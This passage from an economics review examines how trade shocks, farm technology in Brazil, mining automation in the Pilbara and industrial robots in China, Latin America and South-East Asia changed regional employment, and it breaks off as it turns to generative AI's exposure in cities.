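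Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, studied the same surge in imports and reached the opposite conclusion, that connections between regions added to the losses. Employment and wages grew more slowly in commuting zones that were close to zones facing more import competition. Adão and colleagues estimate that Chinese imports eliminated around three million American jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly ten times as many as earlier models of trade between regions implied.

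Adão and colleagues' model allows for agglomeration, so when some firms in a region close, those that remain become less productive and buy less from neighbouring regions. In Ugolini and Verma's model, shrinking does not make a region less productive, which leaves more room for its competitors to gain. Nearby zones may have lost customers while more distant producers of the same goods gained some, but this would not reconcile the two national estimates.

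The finding that growth was weaker near exposed zones depends less on a model than either estimate of the total does. It suggests that places near a declining region usually lose more from reduced business than they gain from weaker competition.

Automation should work differently from imports, though neither study tests this. When factories in one region install machines and cut their prices, their customers elsewhere pay less for supplies and competing factories lose sales. A town in the interior could therefore gain from robots on the coast if it buys parts made there, but lose if it makes the same parts by hand.

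Such effects also complicate the regional comparisons used to study robots and AI. The earlier example of a town and a city assumed that nationwide effects changed employment equally in both. Adão and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic when regions trade more with some regions than with others. Suppose robots lower employment by 1 percentage point in a car-making town, which researchers compare with a town without robots. If the second town loses 0.3 points because its factory cannot match the new, lower prices, the comparison shows a loss of only 0.7 points. If it instead gains 0.3 points from cheaper parts, the comparison shows a loss of 1.3 points.

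## What labour-saving technology does to farming and mining frontiers

Frontier regions often depend on world markets more than large cities do. A soy or iron-ore district sells one or two products, mostly abroad, and has few other employers. When machines replace workers in these remote places, the nearest other job may be several hours away.

Much of the income from a frontier's exports goes to people who live elsewhere. The landowners or shareholders may live in a large city, and the tractors, fertiliser and trucks usually come from other regions or countries. Suppose new machinery raises landowners' profits in a district by $10 million a year and cuts workers' wages by $3 million. Their combined income rises by $7 million. But if the workers spent all their wages in the district and the owners spend only 20% of their extra profit there, local spending falls by $1 million. Local spending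 would rise only if the owners spent more than 30% of the extra profit in the district.

### Farm productivity in closed and open economies

*Agricultural Productivity, Comparative Advantage and Economic Growth* (Matsuyama, 1991) showed that whether a country needs productive farms before it can industrialise depends on whether it trades. Economists had long thought that productive farms had to come first. In the paper's model of farming and manufacturing, people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer, and manufacturers become more productive through experience.

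In a closed economy, suppose 60 of every 100 workers grow all the food. If each farm worker produces 50% more and people eat the same amount, 40 workers can feed everyone and the other 20 can work in factories. A small open economy can sell its extra food abroad without lowering the world price. Farm work then pays better, so farms keep their workers or draw some from factories. With fewer people in manufacturing, the country gains less of the experience that makes its factories more productive.

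The theory is about countries, but it should apply even more strongly to regions, because a farming district can usually buy factory goods from the rest of its country without paying tariffs. *Structural Transformation and Comparative Advantage* reports that, as the theory predicts, manufacturing's share of employment tended to grow more slowly in countries that specialised in farm exports. This correlation doesn't show that farm exports held manufacturing back, since countries with weak industry may export crops because they have nothing else to sell.

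Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig studied Indian villages during the Green Revolution, when farmers adopted high-yielding varieties of crops such as wheat and rice. They found that manufacturing grew more slowly in the villages where yields improved most.

Matsuyama's model has only one input, labour, so it cannot represent the difference between a technology that replaces farm workers and one that gives them more work. Farmers in Brazil adopted a technology of each kind at about the same time.

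### Soy and maize in Brazil

*Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016) compares the effects of genetically engineered soy and a second annual crop of maize. The soy seed changes both the machinery and the amount of work needed to control weeds. Because the plant survives a common weedkiller, farmers can spray a field instead of ploughing it. They also need fewer trips with the sprayer, about 1.5 per field compared with 2.5 for ordinary soy. The seed went on sale in the United States in 1996, and Brazil legalised it in 2003. By the 2011–12 season it covered 85% of Brazil's soy area.

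The second maize crop, by contrast, increases the need for labour. Farmers plant it straight after the summer harvest, so the same field produces two crops a year. They need machinery to plant it in time, but growing it still takes more work than leaving the field empty.

Soy technology reduces the demand for farm workers only if farmers cannot easily use the extra labour on the same land. With land, wages and crop prices fixed, the model that Bustos and colleagues use implies that for small changes:

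Change in farm employment ≈ (σ ÷ land's share of farm output − 1) × rise in the work each person can do

σ measures how easily farmers can substitute labour for land. Suppose land's share is 0.6 and a new technology lets each person do 10% more work. Farm employment falls by 5% if σ is 0.3, but rises by 5% if σ is 0.9. A technology that allows a second harvest works like extra land. If it is equivalent to 10% more land, farm employment rises by 10%.

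Bustos and colleagues tested these predictions with a measure of each technology that did not depend on local business conditions. They used estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of how much soy and maize each area could grow, given its soil and climate, with traditional and with modern methods. The difference between the two yields measures how much an area could gain from modernising. The researchers compared changes in 4,149 municipalities, using farm censuses from 1996 and 2006 and population censuses from 2000 and 2010.

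The table shows the estimated effects, relative to other municipalities, of a potential gain one standard deviation above average. One standard deviation is 0.85 tonnes per hectare for soy and 1.8 for maize.

| Outcome | Soy | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Value of farm output per worker | +11% | −6% |
| Farm workers per hectare | −5% | +6% |
| Farming's share of employment | −1.8 points | +1.1 points |
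| Manufacturing's share of employment | +1.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Number of manufacturing jobs | +17% | −7% |
| Manufacturing wages | −2% | +3% |

The maize results fit Matsuyama's argument and the Indian evidence, since better yields kept people on farms. Soy moved people off farms, even though Brazil exports it heavily. Whether productive farms hold back local industry therefore depends both on whether the economy trades and on how the technology changes the demand for labour.

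The large rise in manufacturing jobs came from a low base, since manufacturing provided only 10% of jobs in the average municipality in 2000, while farming provided 38%. When Bustos and colleagues gave more weight to municipalities with more workers, the effect on farming's share of employment was only about a third as large. Some of the new factory jobs were probably in processing crops or supplying farms, but at least 60% of the effect on manufacturing's share came from other kinds of manufacturing.

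The "modern methods" in the yield estimates include fertiliser and machinery as well as better seeds, so the measure could capture the modernisation of farming in general. But municipalities with a large potential gain in soy planted more of the engineered variety and less ordinary soy, which suggests that the seed itself mattered. These municipalities were also richer and less rural to begin with, but the results barely changed when Bustos and colleagues allowed for such differences. Earlier trends in manufacturing did not explain the results either.

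The evidence on maize is somewhat weaker. Brazilian farmers developed the second crop themselves, so its timing may have depended on other changes in the economy. The local data also do not separate the two maize harvests.

### Where the farm workers went

Municipalities with larger potential gains in soy lost more people to the rest of Brazil than they attracted, and migration accounted for about a third of the adjustment. That share seems larger than in the American factory towns hit by imports, though the measures differ. Most of those who left farming but stayed in the area moved into manufacturing, and the share of workers in services hardly changed.

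Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Industrialization without Innovation*, followed workers through census and social security records, using microregions (groups of neighbouring municipalities) to approximate local labour markets. The workers who left farming were mainly unskilled, and they went mostly into manufacturing industries that spend little on research, such as meat processing and tobacco. In these industries, former farm workers in formal jobs earned about 27% less than existing staff. The gap was 12% among people of similar age, education and other recorded traits.

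A microregion with a potential soy gain one standard deviation larger than average had a 7% larger increase in the size of its manufacturing sector, but its manufacturing productivity grew 1.5% a year more slowly. The shift towards simpler industries explains at most 8% of the slowdown. Most of the slowdown happened within industries, partly because workers new to manufacturing were less productive than existing workers, at least at first.

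Productivity growth also slowed in more advanced industries, such as pharmaceuticals and medical equipment, which did not hire the former farm workers. These industries' spending on innovation fell by 20% relative to other regions, as measured by the pay of workers whose job descriptions include tasks such as developing new products. Some of these workers moved to the simpler industries, and about a third of those who moved took jobs that involved no innovation. Bustos and colleagues suggest that the growth of simple manufacturing made innovation in advanced industries less worthwhile. A region can therefore replace lost farm jobs with factory jobs and still fall further behind in productivity.

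In China, workers who left farming also lowered labour costs for the firms that hired them, but these firms were in cities. Clément Imbert and three co-authors studied temporary shocks to Chinese agriculture that pushed people out of rural areas. Urban firms hired more workers and adopted less technology that favours machinery over labour. The shocks did not come from farm machines, so the study cannot show where workers displaced by machines would have gone. It does suggest that people who leave farms can slow automation in the places they move to.

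### Where the profits went

The soy areas had no clear increase in service employment, even though higher farm income should also create jobs in shops, restaurants and building firms. Land ownership may explain this. Small family farms made up 76% of the farms that mainly grew soy in 2006 but covered only 15% of the area. Owners of large estates are more likely to live or shop in a city.

Income per person grew faster in municipalities with larger potential soy gains, especially where family farms were common. Even there, the share of workers in services did not rise. Absentee ownership is therefore a plausible but probably incomplete explanation. The owners' spending may also have created service jobs across the country, which a comparison between municipalities would miss.

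Bank records show more directly how money left the soy areas. *Capital Accumulation and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Garber and Ponticelli, 2020) used data on deposits and loans at every commercial bank branch in Brazil from 1996 to 2010. A municipality with a soy gain one standard deviation larger than average had a 10.7% larger increase in farm profits per hectare. For every 10 reais of additional profit, farmers reinvested only about 3.45 reais in agriculture. Deposits at local branches rose 3.3%, but their lending fell nearly 3%.

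To find out where the money went, Bustos and colleagues compared municipalities by which banks had branches there. A bank with many branches in soy areas received more deposits and could lend more elsewhere. Lending rose clearly in municipalities that grew no soy but shared banks with those that did, while soy-growing municipalities had no clear increase.

Richer farmers might also have bought more from these places, raising local firms' demand for loans. Bustos and colleagues therefore compared firms in the same municipality and industry that had borrowed from different banks before the soy boom. Firms whose banks received soy deposits borrowed more and hired more people. Of each additional real lent to firms from these deposits, about 50 cents went to manufacturing, 40 cents to services and just over 1 cent to agriculture.

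A farmer who deposits profits in a bank still owns the money, so these flows differ from profits paid to an absentee landlord. But the soy area loses the investment that its savings finance elsewhere. Local deposits also exclude profits that owners bank in São Paulo or abroad, so the total leaving may be larger.

Capital moved between regions more easily than labour. Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues conclude that savings from the soy areas helped innovative industries grow elsewhere, widening productivity gaps between regions.

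### More soy, fewer workers per hectare

Jobs on a farming frontier can increase even as the number of workers per hectare falls, because farmers may cultivate more land. On Brazilian farms that mainly grew soy, the number of workers per thousand hectares fell 40% between 1996 and 2006, from 28.6 to 17.1, while the area of these farms rose from 9.2 million to 17.9 million hectares. Multiplying workers per hectare by area gives about 263,000 workers in 1996 and 306,000 in 2006, an increase of 16%.

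However, Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli use an annual household survey and report that soy employment fell steadily. Their figures exclude several states in the Amazon and the centre-west, including Pará and Goiás, because early survey coverage there was incomplete, so they may miss some of the places where soy was expanding. The farm census, meanwhile, leaves out people who work for contractors. If a farmer dismisses three labourers and pays a contractor to spray the fields, the census records three lost jobs and none gained.

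Whether soy adds or removes farm jobs also depends on how people used the land before. In 1996, farms growing crops such as cassava, beans, cotton and sugar cane employed about 170 people per thousand hectares, and cattle ranches employed 26. Soy employed 17 in 2006. At that rate, replacing those crops with soy removes about 153 jobs per thousand hectares, while replacing pasture removes only 9. Planting soy on newly cleared land that nobody farmed before adds 17.

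Bustos and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for frontier municipalities, which they define as those where the area used for crops and cattle grew between 1996 and 2006. Employment shifted from farming to manufacturing almost as much there as elsewhere. For each extra tonne per hectare of potential soy yield, farming's share of employment fell by 2.0 percentage points on the frontier and 2.3 points elsewhere, while manufacturing's share rose by 1.9 points on the frontier and 2.3 points elsewhere. Out-migration was also similar. But this definition of the frontier covers more than a third of all municipalities, many of which were probably neither remote nor thinly settled.

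Unlike in other regions, the second maize crop had no clear effect on employment on the frontier. The outflow of savings from soy was also smaller there, probably because farmers needed capital to bring new land into use.

Growing export demand can offset jobs lost to machines. Góes, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in *Exports, Labor Markets, and the Environment*, studied Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2020. They used the growth of world trade in each industry to predict which places would export more. A 10% rise in exports increased formal employment by about 2.5% at first and 4% after three years, and wages by around 2%. Exports came mostly from the industrial South and Southeast in 2000, but by 2010 the Midwest and parts of the Northeast had become more important.

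The total gain in jobs was probably smaller than these figures, because informal employment fell over ten years in the municipalities with larger export gains. Góes and colleagues conclude that formal jobs tend to replace informal ones. Workers who gain social insurance are still better off, but the new formal jobs did not necessarily all go to people without work. The estimates also cover exports of all kinds, so they may not apply fully to soy, which needs few workers.

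A frontier can catch up with the rest of the country in output per person while its landless workers gain little. In *The (Other) China Shock and the Brazilian Soy Boom*, Siewers (2025) examined Brazilian municipalities from 1985 to 2020, using changes in the number of pigs in China to predict demand for soy, a common pig feed. The boom concentrated land in fewer hands and increased economic inequality, especially where large mechanised farms dominated.

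### Driverless trucks and remote control rooms

Mining companies can automate some work and move some of the rest to a distant city. In the Pilbara, an iron-ore district in the north of Western Australia, Rio Tinto began trials of driverless trucks in 2008. In 2010 it opened an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km away, where staff oversee its mines, railways and ports. The trucks follow a digital map and use sensors to avoid obstacles, so one controller can supervise several from a screen. Technicians still have to repair them at the mine.

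Whether such a change benefits the city at the mining town's expense depends on where the workers live. Many Australian miners fly in for a week or more of shifts and then fly home. Suppose a mine employs 200 truck drivers, of whom 50 live in the nearby town and 150 fly in from the city. The company replaces the drivers with 20 controllers in the city and 30 technicians at the mine, 20 of whom fly in.

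| Where the workers live | Drivers before | Controllers and technicians after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining town | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| City | 150 | 40 | −110 |

The city gains the control room, but its residents lose more jobs than the town's. The town's loss is still larger relative to its population. If it has 2,000 working-age residents, losing 40 jobs lowers its employment rate by two percentage points, while losing 110 jobs barely changes the rate in a city of a million. If all the drivers and technicians had lived in the town, it would have lost 170 jobs and the city would have gained 20. Such concentrated losses are a greater risk in developing economies where mines recruit nearby because flights are expensive compared with wages.

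Automation can protect some of the remaining jobs by lowering costs. A mine that spends $62 to produce a tonne of ore worth $60 will eventually close, but cutting the cost to $58 could keep it open. Cheaper production may also make it worthwhile to dig poorer ore or open a new pit. But ore deposits, railways and ports limit how far output can grow, so a mine cannot always expand as a factory might.

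Iron-ore production in the Pilbara grew strongly, largely because of demand from China, while driverless trucks were spreading there, so a rise in mining employment over those years would not show that automation created jobs. Incomes are high in Western Australia's North Outback, which includes the Pilbara, but workers who fly in take most of their pay home, so the high incomes are not evidence that residents gained from automation.

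## What robots did to regions in China, Latin America and South-East Asia

Industrial robots work mainly in factories, so they reach manufacturing regions well before farming or mining frontiers. In developing economies these regions often lie near ports or borders and make goods for foreign buyers. Good access to world markets makes it more likely that factories that automate will increase sales enough to save jobs, but it also makes local jobs depend on foreign buyers and competitors.

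### Job losses in exposed Chinese cities

China has bought more industrial robots each year than any other country since 2013. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) followed about 7,100 Chinese wage workers outside farming from 2010 to 2016. It bases each city's exposure to robots on the city's mix of industries in 2000 and uses the spread of robots in nine European countries as an instrument, much as the American study of robots did. But the survey interviewed the same people every two years, so the researchers could compare each person's work before and after robots became more common in the city's industries.

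When a city's exposure rose by one standard deviation, its workers' chance of having a job fell by 5.4 percentage points relative to workers elsewhere, or about 7% of the sample's average employment rate of 81%. Most of those who lost work were looking for another job. Some seem to have left the labour force, though that estimate is less precise.

Among people in exposed cities who kept working, hourly earnings fell by about 8% and monthly hours rose by 8%. Someone who worked 220 hours a month at 20 yuan an hour, close to the sample averages, earned 4,400 yuan. At 18.40 yuan an hour, the same person would need to work about 239 hours, or 9% more, to earn as much. Annual earnings showed no clear change, so annual data alone would not show the fall in hourly pay. The evidence on earnings is weaker than the evidence on employment because it stops in 2014 and relies on what people told interviewers.

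The fall was largest, at 7.2 percentage points, for people with no more than a middle-school education, and there was no clear fall for those with at least three years of college. It was 6.9 points for people aged 45 to 59 and 3.7 points for those aged 16 to 24. In exposed cities, older workers were more likely to retire early and younger ones were more likely to take technical training.

An earlier version of the study, *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), found that families in exposed cities borrowed about 10% more and did not cut their spending. In the United States, shops and builders lost business when robots reduced factory workers' incomes. Borrowing may have spared Chinese shops the same losses for a few years, but families cannot keep borrowing to replace lost pay.

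Cars dominate the American estimates, whereas electronics matters most in China. The results were similar when Giuntella and colleagues left electronics out and when they allowed for each city's trade and foreign investment. An even earlier version, *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (2019), also found large falls in employment and wages in city-level data from 2000 to 2016.

### How robots protected jobs when exports slowed

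China's manufacturing exports grew by 30% in 2010 but shrank by 7% in 2016. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, studied how robots affected the resulting job losses in 296 prefectures. They used customs records of the robots that local firms had imported by 2010, which come closer to measuring adoption than a score based on the local mix of industries.

When exports slowed, employment held up better in prefectures with more robots. Ma and colleagues compare a prefecture at the 75th percentile of robot use with one at the 25th, which had no robots. With an average export slowdown, the yearly change in the employment rate was about 0.16 percentage points more favourable in the prefecture with robots.

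Tax records suggest why. As exports slowed, firms in prefectures with more robots increased their sales within China more than firms elsewhere did, with no clear difference in export sales. Lower costs may have helped them win customers at home to replace those lost abroad. Employment outside manufacturing also held up better in these prefectures, perhaps because the factories bought more local services. The benefit went mainly to educated workers, including managers with degrees.

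A less favourable explanation is that firms with robots may have cut fewer jobs because they had fewer workers to begin with. Suppose a factory without robots needs 100 workers to fill its orders and a similar factory with robots needs 60. If both lose a tenth of their orders, the first cuts 10 jobs and the second cuts 6, even if the robots did nothing to attract customers. However, Ma and colleagues found that firms with more robots in 2010 did not have clearly fewer workers relative to their assets. Together with the rise in domestic sales, this suggests that the robots did more than reduce the number of jobs that could be lost.

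The size of the effect, 0.16 points, is doubtful. Ma and colleagues report an average of about 15 robots per thousand workers in 2010, which would mean millions of robots across China's hundreds of millions of workers. Yet they also cite industry figures showing that Chinese firms installed only about 15,000 robots that year. The customs data may still rank prefectures correctly, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

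### Why both Chinese results can hold

Robots can lower employment on average and still limit the fall in employment when exports slow. The table illustrates this with invented changes in the employment rate of two cities.

| Cause of the change | City without robots | City with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0 | −0.5 points |
| Export slowdown | −1.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Total | −1.0 points | −1.2 points |

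The city with robots loses 0.3 points less to the slowdown, the kind of difference Ma and colleagues set out to measure. It still loses more employment overall, which would fit the findings of Giuntella and colleagues.

This resolves only part of the disagreement, because Ma and colleagues also found that prefectures with more robots had better employment growth apart from the slowdown. Timing may account for some of the rest. Ma and colleagues counted robots firms had imported by 2010, while Giuntella and colleagues studied the much larger number that arrived afterwards. A factory may dismiss workers when it installs robots and hire again years later, once lower costs have brought in more orders.

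The studies also cover different people. Giuntella and colleagues followed people who were already wage workers in 2010, while Ma and colleagues counted everyone employed in a prefecture, including graduates in their first jobs. A prefecture can gain jobs while its older workers lose theirs, as happened in American areas that faced Chinese imports. This cannot fully explain the different results, since the 2019 version of Giuntella and colleagues' study also found losses in whole cities.

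Both studies found that less educated workers did worse than graduates. This finding is more certain than the effect of robots on total employment in Chinese cities.

### Coast and interior in China

The Chinese cities most exposed to robots are mainly in the richer east. According to research that Ma and colleagues cite, about a fifth of firms in Huizhou, near the coast of Guangdong, had adopted robots, while no firms in Qianjiang, in inland Hubei, had. At least a quarter of prefectures had imported no robots by 2010.

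The east should have lost more jobs to robots than the interior if robots reduce employment by the same amount per unit of exposure everywhere, but it should have benefited more if they mainly protected employment when exports slowed. Neither study shows which happened, because both remove most of the difference between coast and interior before estimating the effect of robots.

Giuntella and colleagues checked their results by allowing for every change that affected a whole region in a given year, which in effect compares each city only with others in its region. The losses remained, so they do not simply reflect different growth rates in east and west. But the check cannot show whether the east as a whole did worse than other regions. Ma and colleagues compare places within provinces, which leaves the same question open.

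Li and Zhou, in *Robot Adoption and Urban Total Factor Productivity*, compare China's regions directly, using data on 286 cities from 2003 to 2017. They find that robots raised total factor productivity, the output a city gets from given amounts of labour and capital, more in western and less developed areas than in the east. This suggests that robots could help the interior catch up in productivity, but it is weak evidence about jobs, since a factory also becomes more productive if it makes the same goods with fewer workers. The western estimate must also rest on fairly few robots.

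Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, found that people in provinces more exposed to imported robots tended to have higher incomes between 2014 and 2022. People in routine occupations tended to have lower incomes. These associations do not show that robots raised anyone's income. Provinces with advanced export industries attract both robots and well-paid workers, so incomes there might have been higher anyway.

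The evidence is too weak to say whether robots widened or narrowed the employment gap between China's coast and its interior. But it shows that being near the coast did not protect less educated workers in cities exposed to robots.

Migration did little to spread the effects. Giuntella and colleagues found no sign that exposure to robots made people move away. Ma and colleagues found no clear effect on prefectures' populations, and point to China's household registration system, which limits migrants' access to local services. In the United States, by contrast, fewer people moved to areas exposed to robots.

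### Robots and tools in Brazil

Factories also buy machines other than robots, and some of these create work for the people who operate them. *Robots, Tools, and Jobs* (de Souza and Li, 2023, revised 2025) separates these machines from robots, using data on formal jobs in Brazil from 1997 to 2014. The contrast between the two resembles the one between soy and maize technology on Brazilian farms.

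They sorted 535 types of imported machine by comparing official descriptions with Wikipedia articles. They classed a machine as a robot if its description was closest to an article on industrial robots, and as a tool if it was closest to one on hand, power or cutting tools. "Robots" here therefore include computer-controlled lathes and overhead cranes, a much broader group than in the Chinese studies.

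De Souza and Li used a change in import taxes to separate the effect of the machines from local growth. In the early 2000s, Brazil cut its tariffs on machinery from 14% to an average of 8%, partly under pressure from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc. The cuts varied by machine, so they made robots much cheaper for some industries and tools much cheaper for others. The researchers compared employment growth in farming, mining and manufacturing industries across 538 microregions.

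A 10% increase in robot imports lowered employment by about 2.2%, while a 10% increase in tool imports raised it by about 1.7%. If both rose by 10%, the net loss of about 0.5% would be too small to distinguish from zero. Both effects were mainly on people who had not finished high school, especially machine operators.

Cheaper robots also led firms to import more tools, probably because lower costs let them expand. When de Souza and Li left tools out of the calculation, the estimated effect of robots on employment disappeared. They argue that other studies underestimate the harm from robots because they leave out tools. Their broader definition of a robot could also help explain why their estimate is larger than those for rich countries.

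De Souza and Li used a model of the Brazilian economy to estimate the national effects of cheaper robots and tools, whose import prices fell by 49% and 42% respectively between 1997 and 2014. In the model, the two price falls together lowered employment by only 0.3%, raised output by 6.1% and narrowed the pay gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers by 8.5%. Cheaper robots alone would have lowered employment by 0.5% and widened the pay gap by 3.8%.

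The main results are averages for Brazil and do not compare regions such as São Paulo and the Northeast. The two effects need not cancel out in every region, because robot imports went mainly to makers of vehicles and electrical equipment, while most industries bought tools. The table applies the national estimates to two invented regions.

| Region's main industry | Rise in robot imports | Rise in tool imports | Effect of robots on jobs | Effect of tools on jobs | Total |
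|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 20% | 10% | −4.4% | +1.7% | −2.7% |
| Food processing | 5% | 20% | −1.1% | +3.4% | +2.3% |

In this example, cheaper machinery moves jobs from the car-making region to the food-processing region. Brazil's main industrial areas could have lost jobs in this way even if the national total hardly changed.

The division between robots and tools is rough. De Souza and Li had to put every machine into one group or the other, and about 90% of the types counted as tools. But the results were similar when they dropped the machines that were hardest to classify, and when they used a large language model to do the sorting.

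### Informal work as a way of adjusting

Someone who loses a factory job in Brazil or Mexico may not be able to afford a long search for another one. Street trading, casual building work or a job in an unregistered workshop can bring in money sooner. Unemployment may then rise only a little, while many people lose pension rights and other protection.

In *The impact of Robots in Latin America*, Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023) studied how robots affected workers in urban areas of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico from 2004 to 2016. They count salaried employees as informal if their job gives them no right to a pension. Robots are more likely to replace formal employees than informal ones. Large firms can best afford robots, and they also tend to register their staff because inspectors notice large firms more easily than small ones.

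The average district gained 0.027 robots per thousand workers a year. An increase of that size raised the unemployment rate by about 0.10 percentage points and the share of salaried employees in informal jobs by 0.23 points, relative to other districts. Labour markets improved in most districts over the period, so the more exposed districts mostly just improved less.

The informal share can rise even if displaced workers do not find informal jobs. The table shows an invented town with a labour force of 1,000, where robots eliminate 20 formal jobs.

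| | Before | All 20 become unemployed | 12 find informal jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal employees | 600 | 580 | 580 |
| Informal employees | 350 | 350 | 362 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 70 | 58 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Informal share of employees | 36.8% | 37.6% | 38.4% |

When formal jobs disappear, the informal share of employment rises even if nobody takes an informal job, so the number of informal jobs is a better test of whether displaced workers moved into informal work. Brambilla and colleagues found a clear fall in formal jobs. Their estimates for informal employees and the self-employed were positive but too imprecise to rule out no change. Informal work probably absorbed some displaced workers, but the data do not show how many.

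The evidence of such a move is clearest among people with a secondary education, who lost formal jobs and more often worked informally. Less educated people were more likely to become unemployed. Nearly half of them already worked informally, which may have left less room for informal work to grow. Unemployment and informality changed little among people over 50, unlike in China, where older workers lost the most.

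The estimated effects look too large. In a district with a million workers, an increase of 0.027 robots per thousand workers is 27 robots, and a rise of 0.10 percentage points in unemployment is about 1,000 people. Each robot would put about 37 people out of work, compared with a local loss of six jobs per robot in the United States. Brambilla and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effects and suggest that firms that bought robots may also have installed software or outsourced work, in which case the estimates would include the effects of those changes.

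De Souza and Li found no clear effect of robots or tools on the number of fines for hiring workers informally in Brazil. Fines are only an indirect measure of informal work, because inspectors rarely find every unregistered worker and self-employed street traders have no employer to fine.

The districts most exposed to robots made cars, plastics, machinery, metal goods or food, while those that relied on farming, textiles or services had little exposure. Leaving out the car industry or the capital districts did not change the results much. The results suggest that robots held back industrial areas relative to less industrial ones, which differs from the usual pattern of gains for cities and losses elsewhere. But the study leaves out rural residents, and in Brazil and Mexico each district is a whole state, so it cannot show how the gap between a large city and the surrounding countryside changed.

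### Robots in other countries

A region with no robots can still lose jobs to robots elsewhere. Suppose an American company buys a car part from a factory in a Mexican town for $10, including transport, because making it by hand in the United States would cost $14. If robots cut the American cost to $9.50, the company can save money by making the part at home. The Mexican factory then loses the order, even though its own workers and machines have not changed. Economists call this return of production reshoring.

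The losses can also include jobs that are never created. The American company might keep its existing Mexican supplier but build its next factory in Ohio. Employment in the Mexican town would then stay the same instead of rising, and a count of factory closures would not include this loss.

Marius Faber found in a 2020 paper that American automation reduced employment in Mexican local labour markets with close export links to the United States. Maurice Kugler and colleagues found the same in Colombia. Ma and colleagues cite both papers among several that link automation in richer countries to lower employment and wages in developing ones.

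Market access therefore brings a risk as well as a benefit. A Mexican factory near the border can reach American buyers cheaply, which helps it grow as long as those buyers need its workers. But if American competitors automate, it has more to lose than a factory in a remote town that sells only locally. Selling to several countries or making several products might reduce the risk, though rich countries often automate the same industries at about the same time.

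Automation abroad can also create work in developing economies. Ma and colleagues cite research by Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb, who found that firms that automate may move more work abroad because they need more people for tasks machines cannot do. If robots weld more car bodies in Spain, for example, a foreign supplier may receive more orders for hand-sewn seat covers. Whether an export region gains or loses depends partly on whether its work competes with the robots or supplies the factories that use them.

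Foreign robots also complicate studies that use European robots as an instrument, because the robots may help European factories take orders away from Latin American ones, which would affect local jobs directly. Brambilla and colleagues tested for this by giving less weight to European countries that export more to Latin America, and found similar results. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule out competition in other markets where European and Latin American firms both sell.

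### Skilled gains and low-skilled losses in South-East Asia

The results for South-East Asia are more favourable overall. The World Bank (2025) estimates that between 2018 and 2022, robots in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam created about 2 million jobs for skilled formal workers (4.3% of that group) and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers (3.3%).

These percentages imply that the five countries had about 47 million skilled and 42 million low-skilled formal workers, so the net gain of 600,000 jobs is about 0.7% of formal employment. A fairly small error in the estimate for either group could change the net figure a lot, so the separate estimates are more informative than the total.

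The estimates come from *Future Jobs*, a book by World Bank economists (Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues, 2025). Exposure scores measure whether a machine can do a task, and the book also considers whether the machine is worth buying.

Employment registers do not record which jobs exist because of robots, so totals like these require an estimate of what employment would have been without the additional robots. This makes them much less certain than a count of workers. They also depend on how robots affected firms that did not buy them, such as suppliers that gained orders or competitors that lost them.

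In Viet Nam, employment rose by about 10% and labour income by about 5% in locations with greater robot use, according to *How New Technologies Are Reshaping Work in East Asia and Pacific* (2025). The World Bank attributes the gains to higher productivity, which let factories expand enough to make up for the tasks that robots took over.

This is the opposite of the result for American car-making areas and exposed Chinese cities. The earlier formula for employment makes it plausible for export factories that can win many new customers by cutting prices. But investors who open a large new factory bring robots and jobs at the same time, often to places that already have good roads, ports and suppliers, so some of the 10% may reflect where they chose to build.

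If the result is right, robots widened the employment gap between Viet Nam's factory regions and places without robots. That gap is not necessarily between cities and the countryside, since an industrial zone can be outside a large city. The 10% figure also does not separate any gain on the coast from any gain in the interior. The combined totals for the other four countries do not identify which regions gained the skilled jobs or lost the low-skilled ones.

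The gains also hide losses within the same places. The World Bank's *New Technologies Have Boosted Employment in East Asia and Pacific* (2025) reports that technology pushed lower-skilled and older workers into informal jobs. For example, a district could gain engineers and technicians while its former packers sold food by the roadside. Its total employment might rise even though many poorer residents had lost secure work.

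### Where robots are too rare to measure

Few studies cover sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, and in many of their regions an effect would be hard to detect even with good data. Brazil, one of the largest users of robots in Latin America, had only about 0.09 robots per thousand workers in 2016. At that density, a region with a million adults, 600,000 of them in work, would have 54 robots. If each robot eliminated six local jobs, as in the United States, the region would lose 324 jobs and its employment rate would fall by 0.03 percentage points.

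A typical household survey could not measure such a change. With a sample of 2,000 randomly chosen adults in the region, its estimate of the employment rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, more than sixty times the effect. Comparing many regions helps, but only if some have far more robots than others. Finding no effect in such data would not show that robots are harmless, because the estimate would be too imprecise.

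Automation can affect regions that have few robots. Industrial robots made up only 0.5% of the types of machinery Brazil imported in 2019, so local firms can automate a great deal without buying one. A garment district in Bangladesh could also lose orders to automated factories abroad, which a survey of robots in its own factories would not show.

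## Whether generative AI keeps, reverses or widens the gap

A firm needs little more than an internet connection and a subscription to start using generative AI, so the technology can spread to offices in places that will never have an industrial robot. It also does different work from robots, which weld, paint and pack. Generative AI writes, programs, analyses information and answers questions, and large cities have more jobs of that kind. Cities that lost few jobs to robots could therefore lose jobs to generative AI, or they could take most of the gains from it.

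### Why exposure moved to the cities

By the OECD's measure, 32% of urban workers and 21% of other workers are exposed to generative AI. Within the European Union, the figures are 36% in cities and 21% in rural areas. In Colombia, Greece and Romania, exposure is more than 17 percentage points higher in urban areas. *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia* (2026), from the Czech central bank, also finds that exposure is concentrated in larger urban areas and better-paid jobs.

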